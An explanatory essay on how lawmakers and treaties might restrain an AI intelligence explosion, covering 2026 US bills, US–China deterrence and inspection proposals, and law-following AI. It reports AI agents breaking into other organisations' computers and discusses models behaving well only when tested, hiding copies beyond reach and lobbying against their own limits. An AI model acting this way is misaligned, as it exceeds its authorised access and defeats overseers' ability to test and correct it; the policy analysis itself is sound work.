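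The US government has shown little interest in a speed limit. In September President Donald Trump rejected calls to slow down because he thought the United States had to stay ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary framework. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would be compulsory, but according to the law firm King & Spalding's *from voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, it would only require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce. A company that kept its model for research could apparently avoid this duty.

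Trump's concern about China is a serious objection to a wait that applies only in the United States. If the wait delayed each generation by the full 90 days while Chinese developers continued at the same pace, an American lead of 6 to 12 months would disappear after two to four generations. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and he wants the two governments to coordinate. The wait would last longer if China adopted it too, but each government would then have to check what the other's companies were doing inside their data centres.

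## Bans on superintelligence and agreements between states

Pacing helps only if people can still steer an intelligence explosion after slowing it down. Some lawmakers and researchers conclude that the law has to prevent a singularity, because it may be impossible to govern once it has begun. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, said that nobody could yet build AI that trains itself, "but we shouldn't get to the point where we actually are doing it", according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*.

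This position uses the definitional argument as a reason to legislate early, but it needs two further premises. The first is that there is a serious chance the result will be terrible. Irreversibility alone is no objection, since doctors eradicated smallpox hoping it would never return. The second is that people cannot tell where the point of no return lies. Otherwise they could start the process, collect the benefits and stop in time.

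The premise about the point of no return is easier to defend, because in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice even that their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The premise about a terrible result is more controversial, and not every supporter of a ban claims to be sure of it. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Senator Sanders accepted that the experts' fears may be "misplaced" but thought Congress should act on them anyway. Someone unsure of the premise can still support a ban, because a legislature can lift a ban that proves unnecessary but might not be able to undo a singularity.

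### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced his bill on 3 September 2026. OpenAI released Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). AGI usually means AI that can reason as well as people. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

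The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, first defined this as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. By 23 September the definition had narrowed to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to the press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

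If Brockman was right about Astra, the first definition might have outlawed a product already on its way to customers. The second is less likely to, but it doesn't specify which humans the AI has to exceed. A prosecutor would need to know whether Congress meant an average adult or the best specialist in each subject. A model that beats an average adult in most subjects may already exist, but one that beats the best specialist in each of them would be much more advanced.

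The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Casar said the bill would immediately halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". This second ban could matter more for the start of a singularity, because a model could be very good at AI research while being far from superintelligent. A ban on superintelligence alone might therefore take effect only after an intelligence explosion had begun. The precursor ban could apply earlier, but it would need careful wording, since even ordinary chatbots have some capacity to deceive humans.

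The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The EU presumes systemic risk at the same threshold, which is a tenth of the one in an earlier American bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The imaginary Californian developer that used 2 × 10^26 operations could not lawfully have trained its model during the pause, so its staff would not have had that model to use internally.

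After the pause, companies would submit plans to the department before developing a model and obtain its approval before public deployment. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. California's SB 53 does not give any official this power. The power would matter most for internal deployment, because a company could otherwise use a model for months before asking to release it.

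Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The company could lose its authorisation to operate and the intellectual property and assets involved. Unlike damages, these penalties could apply even if nobody had been harmed.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, said an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

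In December 2026 both versions of the bill were still in committee. Landes reports that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, which Sanders plans to do in January. If Congress passed it, President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers.

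### Banning a process instead of an ability

Khanna supports the Sanders and Casar bill but announced his own on 28 September. According to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026), his Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. It would therefore ban a method of developing AI, however capable the resulting system was. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes the target as AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input. A new agency would enforce the rules and receive reports from independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory.

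The phrase "without human input" could leave a large loophole. A company might have one employee approve each new training run and argue that a human was still involved, even if AI did 99% of the work. A ban would need to state how much of the research people must do, or which decisions they must make themselves.

Khanna's criminal penalties are more precise. They would apply to developers who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. A court can establish whether somebody disabled logging much more easily than whether a model surpasses humanity. But these penalties would not have applied to the OpenAI staff who misjudged an alert in June 2026, because they did not disable anything.

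Both bills came after the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published in October 2025. The statement, whose signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed. The ban it proposes could end once these conditions were met, whereas the permanent prohibition in the Sanders and Casar bill would last until Congress repealed it.

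### An offence that shows only after training

Suppose a law banned breeding dogs that grow heavier than 80 kilograms. A breeder cannot measure a dog's adult weight before the dog is born. Inspectors could forbid the mating of two very large dogs, but some of the puppies that would have been born would have stayed under the limit, and two medium-sized dogs would occasionally produce one that exceeded it.

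A ban on superintelligence has a similar problem, because developers find out what a model can do mostly by testing it after training. If a team had good reason to believe that its model would stay below the legal limit, and the model then exceeded that limit, a jury would probably not find the team reckless, even though the forbidden system would now exist.

A regulator could require developers to test a model during training. For example, a developer might have to stop and examine the unfinished model each time the total number of operations doubled after 10^25, which would mean four checks in a run that ended at 2 × 10^26. These checks would catch some surprises, but many abilities appear only in later stages of training or when the model gets better tools. A model might also behave differently because it recognised the test.

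Nobody could directly test the other half of the definition, the ability to disempower humanity, because a successful test would cause that catastrophe. Evaluators would have to infer it from more limited abilities, such as breaking into computers or manipulating people, and decide how much of each to allow.

The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. That could work if the finished model were a file on a few known disks, but it would be much harder if the model were running and had copied itself elsewhere. In July 2026 OpenAI had trouble finding every version of a much weaker model family. A destruction order is therefore useful mainly before the point of no return, and the ban depends on measures that apply even earlier.

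The limit of 10^25 operations is such a measure, since a developer knows how large a training run will be before it begins. But it would not stay effective for long. A developer could train a model equivalent to the Californian one within the limit after about 26 months if training efficiency doubled every six months, or after a little over four months if it doubled every month. The pause might slow these improvements by keeping the best models out of the research, but developers could still experiment with smaller ones.

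Sanders's earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would restrict construction rather than abilities or operations. It would stop new data centres from being built until Congress had passed a law to protect the public from AI. Building sites are hard to hide, and restrictions on them can be popular. According to Landes, voters in US communities approved about 33 measures restricting data centres in November, though mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. But existing data centres would keep running, and an intelligence explosion driven by software might not need new ones.

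### Why one country's ban may not be enough

A federal ban would bind companies in the United States, where most frontier developers are, but developers in China could continue. If Amodei is right about the size of the American lead, Chinese companies would catch up within a year and then pull ahead. The ban might therefore delay the start of a singularity by little more than that lead, and Chinese companies would be responsible for it instead of American ones.

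Sanders and Casar accept that they need other countries' cooperation, and their bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

In *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman discussed how the prospect of a decisive military advantage tempts states to race, while the danger of an accident in a hurried project gives them a reason to cooperate. Which motive is stronger depends partly on how bad a government expects the accident to be.

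A simple example shows how much this belief matters. Two rival states can each race to build superintelligence or stop. If both stop, each gets a benefit of 50 from safer kinds of AI. If only one races, there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that harms both. Otherwise, the state that races gets 100 and the other gets nothing. If both race, they cut corners, which raises the chance of catastrophe to 20%. Otherwise, each gets 50 on average. The table gives the average result for one state.

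| Harm to each state from a catastrophe | Both stop | It races, the rival stops | It stops, the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 90 | −5 | 20 |
| 500 | 50 | 70 | −25 | −60 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 45 | −50 | −160 |

If the harm is as large as the prize, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that both stopped. They therefore need a treaty with inspections and penalties. If the harm is 500, a state wants to race only if it expects the other to stop, so each may try to frighten the other into giving up. If the harm is 1,000, neither wants to race even if the other stops, and a treaty is needed mainly to reassure each state that the other understands the danger in the same way.

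That reassurance matters because if one government believes in the first row and the other in the third, the worried one stops and the confident one races. Sharing better evidence about the risk with a rival could therefore partly substitute for a treaty. Khanna expects Beijing to be receptive because a more closed society has more to fear from AI that nobody controls. Trump assumed that there would be a winner when he told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

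### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain one another without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence unopposed, for fear that the rival would either dominate the world or lose control of the superintelligence. A great power could therefore threaten to wreck a rival's project.

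A state would carry out the threat in steps, first spying on its rival's laboratories. If it saw a dangerous project, it could secretly sabotage the training, for example through hackers or an insider. It could then openly attack the data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments explain in advance what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection.

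This approach could restrain a country that would never join a treaty, because it requires neither trust nor agreement. It also targets development, so a company could not escape it by keeping its model in-house. But in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under the AI version, it has to strike first, based on what its spies think a laboratory is about to achieve.

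Those spies could easily be wrong. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that states may not be able to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. Satellite images show buildings and cooling towers but not a better training method. A government might then attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one that used few chips.

Sabotage could also come too late. Suppose a government takes three months to confirm a report and prepare an attack. In the growth table used earlier, the first doubling takes six months, so this delay would cover only half of it. If the delay began just after the tenth doubling, software would double about twelve more times before the attack. Sabotage would therefore have to begin while the project still looked fairly ordinary, when an attack would be hardest to justify. Destroying data centres would also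 achieve little once copies of the model were running in other countries.

Accidents could set off the standoff too. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew at first who was behind the July 2026 attack. If the agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might reasonably have suspected the American government of sabotage.

### A treaty with inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an agreement that would give states a less violent way to check on each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the limit in the Sanders and Casar bill. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and accept monitoring.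 Clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in declared facilities that inspectors could monitor.

The chip limit makes the training limit harder to break. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them need about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. Someone with 16 chips could therefore train a small model without telling anybody, but would need years to exceed the main training limit.

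Better training methods would also weaken these limits. After ten doublings in training efficiency, 16 chips running for a year could train a model as capable as one that takes about 2 × 10^26 operations to train today. If efficiency doubled every six months, ten doublings would take five years. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

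The ban on research is the proposal's most intrusive part. It is also the hardest to enforce, because an idea for a better algorithm can fit on a sheet of paper, while a chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. States would have to watch researchers, and universities would have to accept that publishing certain mathematics was a crime. Without the research ban, however, the limits on chips would only delay superintelligence.

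The history of arms control suggests that inspection matters. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly expanding its weapons programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, though Syria had concealed part of its programme. AI research needs large facilities for now, as chemical weapons do, but a small team could easily hide the knowledge, as with biological weapons.

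The treaty could still restrain research by AI systems, because those systems need chips to run. But Scher and colleagues want people to keep using today's AI, so large data centres would stay open. Inspectors would have to distinguish copies of a model that were answering customers' questions from copies that were designing its successor. Operators could keep tamper-proof records of what each chip was doing, but governments would have to trust those records or find a way to test them.

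MIRI's draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that advances in AI could make it less effective. A treaty that would work with today's AI methods may be too weak by the time governments want it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to begin a dialogue about AI risks. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) also reported a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could help if one country's AI agents broke into the other's computers, since a government could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. For this to work, the channel would have to be quick and the company responsible would have to know what its agents had done. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

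None of this limits what either country may build, and the two sides use different names for the talks. The Americans call them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which makes them sound more ambitious than they are. Trump has told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" makes it "sound fake", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Under that usage, an agreement to ban superintelligence would cover all AI, including chatbots and spam filters, so the drafters of any treaty would have to write their own definition of the term.

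Khanna called the dialogue a useful first step and suggested a working group of technologists from both countries. By December he wanted a treaty built on global pauses on self-improving AI and AGI, mandatory kill switches and audits, and robust verification. But he told a hearing on 4 December that with Trump in the White House a comprehensive treaty "will not happen tomorrow", according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*. He added that the world could not wait two years, and proposed starting with narrower cooperation to protect the internet.

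In the same speech, Khanna called losing the AI race to China a "nightmare" and warned that Chinese models, which anyone can download, have far fewer constraints on their use in cyberattacks. Wanting to stay ahead of China is consistent with wanting to stop, as long as both countries stop together. Downloadable models are a problem for a treaty, though, because people could keep doing research with copies they had already saved.

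### The case against a halt

Amodei considers a halt both infeasible and undesirable, and his point about verification is strong. A government that stopped its own companies would have to be sure that its rival had done the same, and no inspection system for AI exists yet. A halt requires more political will than his own plan to slow down, but in one respect it is easier to check. Inspectors enforcing a halt need to establish that nobody is carrying out a large training run, whereas to enforce a 90-day wait between countries they would have to know which model did which work, and when.

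The Tribune reports that Khanna thinks Amodei's proposals leave out the obvious step of banning self-improving AI. Amodei would block full self-improvement for a limited period with each new model, so they disagree mainly about whether the block should expire. An end date would make sense if safety research made steady progress. But if the period ended with the main problems unsolved, a regulator would need the power to extend it, and repeated extensions would amount to a pause.

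The Trump administration rejects compulsory limits of either kind. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, created a voluntary process in which developers share frontier models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The process would give officials some warning of what participating companies were about to sell. But because it is voluntary and focuses on public release, it could not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

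The case for this approach is partly economic. Trump said at the United Nations that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". The House speaker, Mike Johnson, argued that Congress understands the technology less well than its developers do. That is true, and it is a good reason for Congress to leave the details to specialists, but a weaker reason to have no binding rules, since the developers themselves did not know what their agents were doing in 2026.

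Trump also trusts the companies to police each other because "their companies are at stake, if something goes wrong". The companies do have a lot to lose, but far less than everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

The most serious objection to a ban is that it would delay or prevent enormous benefits. Casar himself says that his bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hopes for "medical breakthroughs" from AI. Some may come from specialised programs that a ban would permit, but others may need the general research ability it would forbid.

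As a rough calculation, suppose superintelligence would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. A one-year delay would then lead to 6 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance that everyone would die by more than 0.075 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent every death, the reduction would have to exceed 0.75 percentage points.

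Many researchers think the risk is far larger than that. But a delay helps only if people use the time to reduce the risk, for example by learning to monitor AI or by building an inspection system. A longer ban also has to reduce the risk by more. Preventing a tenth of deaths over 50 years would save 300 million people, so a ban of that length would have to lower the risk by 3.75 percentage points to make up for those deaths. A temporary ban with conditions for lifting it, like the one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, is therefore easier to defend than a permanent one.

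## Laws that AI systems themselves would obey

The waiting periods, bans and treaties proposed in 2026 would all bind people or organisations. If AI systems did nearly all the research, faster than anyone could follow, the people responsible might not know whether they were complying. OpenAI did not know for nine days that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Some legal scholars therefore want AI systems themselves to obey the law, and GovAI's September 2026 paper recommends this too.

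*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) gives the fullest version of the idea. It proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents, defined as systems that can do anything a person can do at a computer, with an expert's skill. Developers would have to build agents that refuse to break important laws, even when users order them to.

This position rejects the second premise of the definitional argument, that law works only through people or organisations able to comply with it. If an AI system can read a statute, work out what it requires and act accordingly, it can comply too. A law might then restrain automated researchers even when nobody is watching them.

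### Loyal agents and lawful agents

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for those users. They compare a henchman to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit only because a traffic stop could expose his cargo. An AI henchman would also be less likely than a human accomplice to betray its boss in return for a lighter sentence. Most people would be horrified to own one, but some customers would want an agent that cut legal corners for them, so companies would have a reason to sell it.

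In one of the paper's scenarios, set in 2032, an American president who is losing an election orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. Human officers might refuse such an order. The threat of prosecution might not deter her, because she could expect the courts to grant her immunity, so it matters a great deal whether the agents would refuse too.

AI researchers call a system "intent-aligned" if it does what its user wants. Developers can add ethical limits, but then a few companies choose those limits. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to add legal limits, since elected legislatures make the law and courts can settle what it means. This is a good argument in a democracy, but in a dictatorship an agent that scrupulously followed the law would help enforce the dictator's laws.

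A reader of O'Keefe's earlier essay *Law-Following AI 1* (2022) objected that an AI that follows human preferences will obey an obviously good law anyway. That depends on whose preferences the AI follows, and the president's agents would follow hers.

Older proposals involved translating a few rules into computer code, but today's models can read laws in ordinary language. In a 2023 test that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, GPT-4 applied legal rules correctly to the facts 82.2% of the time, and language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. Newer models presumably know the law much better, but knowing the law does not ensure that they will obey it.

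### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors", which would have duties but, unlike a legal person such as a company, not necessarily any rights. The law would have to attribute an agent's actions to the agent and be able to judge whether they violated its duties. We normally blame the stabber and not the knife, but O'Keefe and colleagues think that if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

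In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds a parallel in Spanish law for giving AI systems legal duties without rights. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge a much uglier precedent, since enslaved people also had legal duties but no rights. They reject slavery as a model for anything, but wonder whether society could withhold rights from AI agents indefinitely once they became economically important.

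In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) examines whether AI should become a full legal person. States grant legal personality either because it is useful, as with companies, or because somebody deserves it, as with human beings. He thinks neither reason is yet strong enough for AI and warns that personality could help companies escape blame. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If a self-driving car were such a person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which would have no assets to pay damages.

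An AI developer could try the same excuse after a break-in. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by keeping developers and users responsible for ensuring their agents follow the law. Chesterman wants strict duties of oversight, traceable code and financial security for possible harm. He still regards AI systems as tools and property, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues think something able to reason about its duties is more than a tool. This disagreement has little practical effect as long as a human or a company still has to pay.

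Governments could also decide in advance whether AI systems can have legal personality. Chesterman mentions laws that would reserve it for humans and their institutions, or let AI systems act on someone's behalf in limited fields such as trading, with liability always traceable to a person. An international charter could stop one country from granting AI a status that others reject.

Superintelligence would be harder to regulate because licences, liability and sanctions all "presume enforceability", as Chesterman puts it, and a superintelligence might predict and defeat any attempt to enforce them. He describes an alternative closer to education, in which developers try to produce "law-abiding minds" by training AI systems to absorb legal principles. The hope is that these systems would keep obeying the law after people had lost the power to punish them, just as most people would not rob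 their neighbours even if the police went on strike.

### Proof before use

A regulator could require proof that an AI agent follows the law before anyone uses it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest testing agents for this and allowing deployment only above a minimum score. They favor this most for agents used by governments, because officials' legal immunities make lawsuits a weak deterrent. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) likewise call for verification before agents receive government power. O'Keefe and colleagues are undecided about requiring approval for private companies' agents, because it could hold back innovation and restrict personal liberty. A milder law might only require developers to disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably.

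A test before deployment would miss the most important agents in an intelligence explosion. O'Keefe and colleagues define deploying an agent as, roughly, making it available for others to use, which excludes a developer using its own model for research. But they also discuss duties on people who develop, possess or use agents, and any of these could apply inside a laboratory. Under such a duty, the imaginary Californian developer would have had to show that its model followed the law before the model began work on a successor.

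Hardware could help enforce such a rule. Manufacturers might be able to design AI chips that run only certified agents, so an uncertified agent could not start work even with no inspector present. Government agents could also refuse to deal with agents without proof of certification. However, each new model would need its own certificate. If testing took two months and building a model took one, testing would limit the pace of research, much as a waiting period would.

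### Whether the systems would obey

This assumes that engineers can make AI systems reliably obedient, which is the main point in dispute. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how. They argue that agents may well break the law even if their developers sincerely try to prevent it, because current training methods cannot strongly guarantee obedience.

The events of 2026 support this warning. By February 2025, OpenAI's published specification already prohibited its models from taking illegal actions. Seventeen months later, its agents broke into Hugging Face. The comparison is a little unfair, since the specification covers models in OpenAI's products, while the agents were an internal prototype and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. But developers also use internal models for research, so those models would have to obey the law too.

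An AI system can also know the law perfectly and still break it because it is wrong about the facts. Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, persuaded itself that its environment was simulated.

Testing cannot prove that an agent will always obey the law. If an agent completes 10,000 varied tasks without breaking the law, a regulator can be about 95% confident that it breaks the law in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 tasks. A laboratory whose agents completed a million tasks a day might still have up to 300 violations a day. This estimate assumes that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. An agent willing to break the law for the people it serves would behave well during the test to avoid being caught.

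AI systems' obedience to the law would also have to survive from one generation to the next. Forethought's estimate of the possible improvement in software corresponds to about 43 doublings. If each doubling needed a new model, and each model had a 99% chance of passing on its obedience to its successor, the chance that obedience survived all 43 steps would be about 65%. At 99.9% per step, it would be about 96%. People could test each generation and repair any faults, but by assumption they could no longer follow the work closely. O'Keefe and colleagues note that trusted AI systems could monitor untrusted ones. The first trusted system would then have to be very reliable, because everything later would depend on it.

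Imperfect obedience could still be useful, as it is among people. Some rules would also be much easier to follow and check than others. "Do not start a training run without a valid permit", for example, leaves far less room for error than the whole of criminal law. Engineers might build agents that reliably obeyed a few rules like this long before they could build ones that obeyed every statute.

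### What a lawful agent could do

AI agents that obeyed every law could still carry out an intelligence explosion, because the AI laws now in force do not forbid an AI system from building a better one. The agents would obey a 90-day wait if Congress enacted one, but without such a law they could work as fast as their chips allowed. Law-following AI can therefore help enforce limits that legislators have set, but it cannot replace those limits.

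Many laws also rely on human limitations without mentioning them. A patent office can function because inventors need time to invent things and write applications. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that a leading company could use AI to file sweeping patents on an unprecedented scale. It also warns of "super-strategy", in which AI helps its users to exploit loopholes and turn rules to their advantage. An agent could do much of this without breaking the law. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that agents will need new laws, and they have not settled which existing laws agents should have to follow.

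An agent would also have to interpret the law. If it relied on its own judgement, it might sincerely reach a conclusion that no court would accept. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but the prediction must not assume that it can bribe the judge or hide the evidence. Some rules that bind governments are unlikely ever to come before a court. If AI research moved very fast, new questions would arise long before judges had answered the old ones, and the agents' predictions would in effect be the law for months or years. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) doesn't claim that they reached a consensus.

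### What can wait for better advice

Lawmakers might hope to close these gaps later with AI advisers, which could find loopholes and draft amendments much faster than people. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait until such advice is available. Searching for new drugs without AI, for example, is less worthwhile if AI will soon do it far better. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late in an intelligence explosion.

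But an AI adviser cannot speed up slow institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a century of technological change in ten years to living through a century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. An AI adviser could not, for example, shorten the minimum 15 days' notice that American law requires the Food and Drug Administration to give before advisory committee meetings. That requirement may have delayed the approval of a Covid vaccine.

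Some problems may arise before good advice is available. For example, a small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country. A superintelligence could not easily restore the balance of power afterwards, because the same group would control it.

Other decisions have to be made early because the chance to make them disappears. It can take years to negotiate a treaty or train officials, and an election decides who will hold office for years afterwards. Agreement can also become harder once people know who is winning. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. They could agree in advance to share, but once one country had won, it would have no reason to sign.

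Politicians have good reason to want every AI agent to obey the law before they know whose AI will be strongest, but a president who already commands the strongest agents may prefer ones that will break the law on request. Lawmakers would also need to decide early how their AI advisers should behave, including whether an adviser should help a politician pursue purely selfish aims. If they left that decision to a badly designed adviser, it might recommend more advisers like itself.

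### Rules that outlast their makers

MacAskill and Moorhouse use space law to show how long an early decision can last. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars countries from claiming the Moon as their territory, has remained effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, though countries agreed to it two years before anyone walked on the Moon. The treaty stays in force by default, and a government that wants to change it has to persuade many others. A clear rule in international law would also make countries more likely to intervene, while they still could, if a company or state tried to seize the resources of the solar system.

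A rule built into AI could last even longer, because people can copy a model exactly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a regime that keeps a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and continually replaces its AI workforce with fresh copies. Two countries could also appoint "treaty bots" to enforce an agreement between them, and the bots might keep enforcing it even after both countries came to regret it.

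Somebody must therefore be able to change the law, and the agents must be able to tell a genuine change from a forged one. Whoever can change it would have enormous power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single American district judge whose ruling changes the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. They suggest giving such cases to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. They also ask whether AI agents in the executive branch should refuse to follow a president's interpretation of the law.

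Unless the law forbade it, lawful agents could also campaign to repeal the limits on their own research, and they might be better at it than any human lobbyist. A legislature could ban them from lobbying on these limits, or require a long delay and a second vote before any repeal took effect, but either safeguard would also make it harder to correct a mistake.

If people could still change the law, and AI systems obeyed the changes, people would have some control over even a very fast process. The definitional argument's first premise, that the process is beyond human control, would then also be false. If nobody could change the law, it might still restrain the systems, but people could not correct any mistakes in it.
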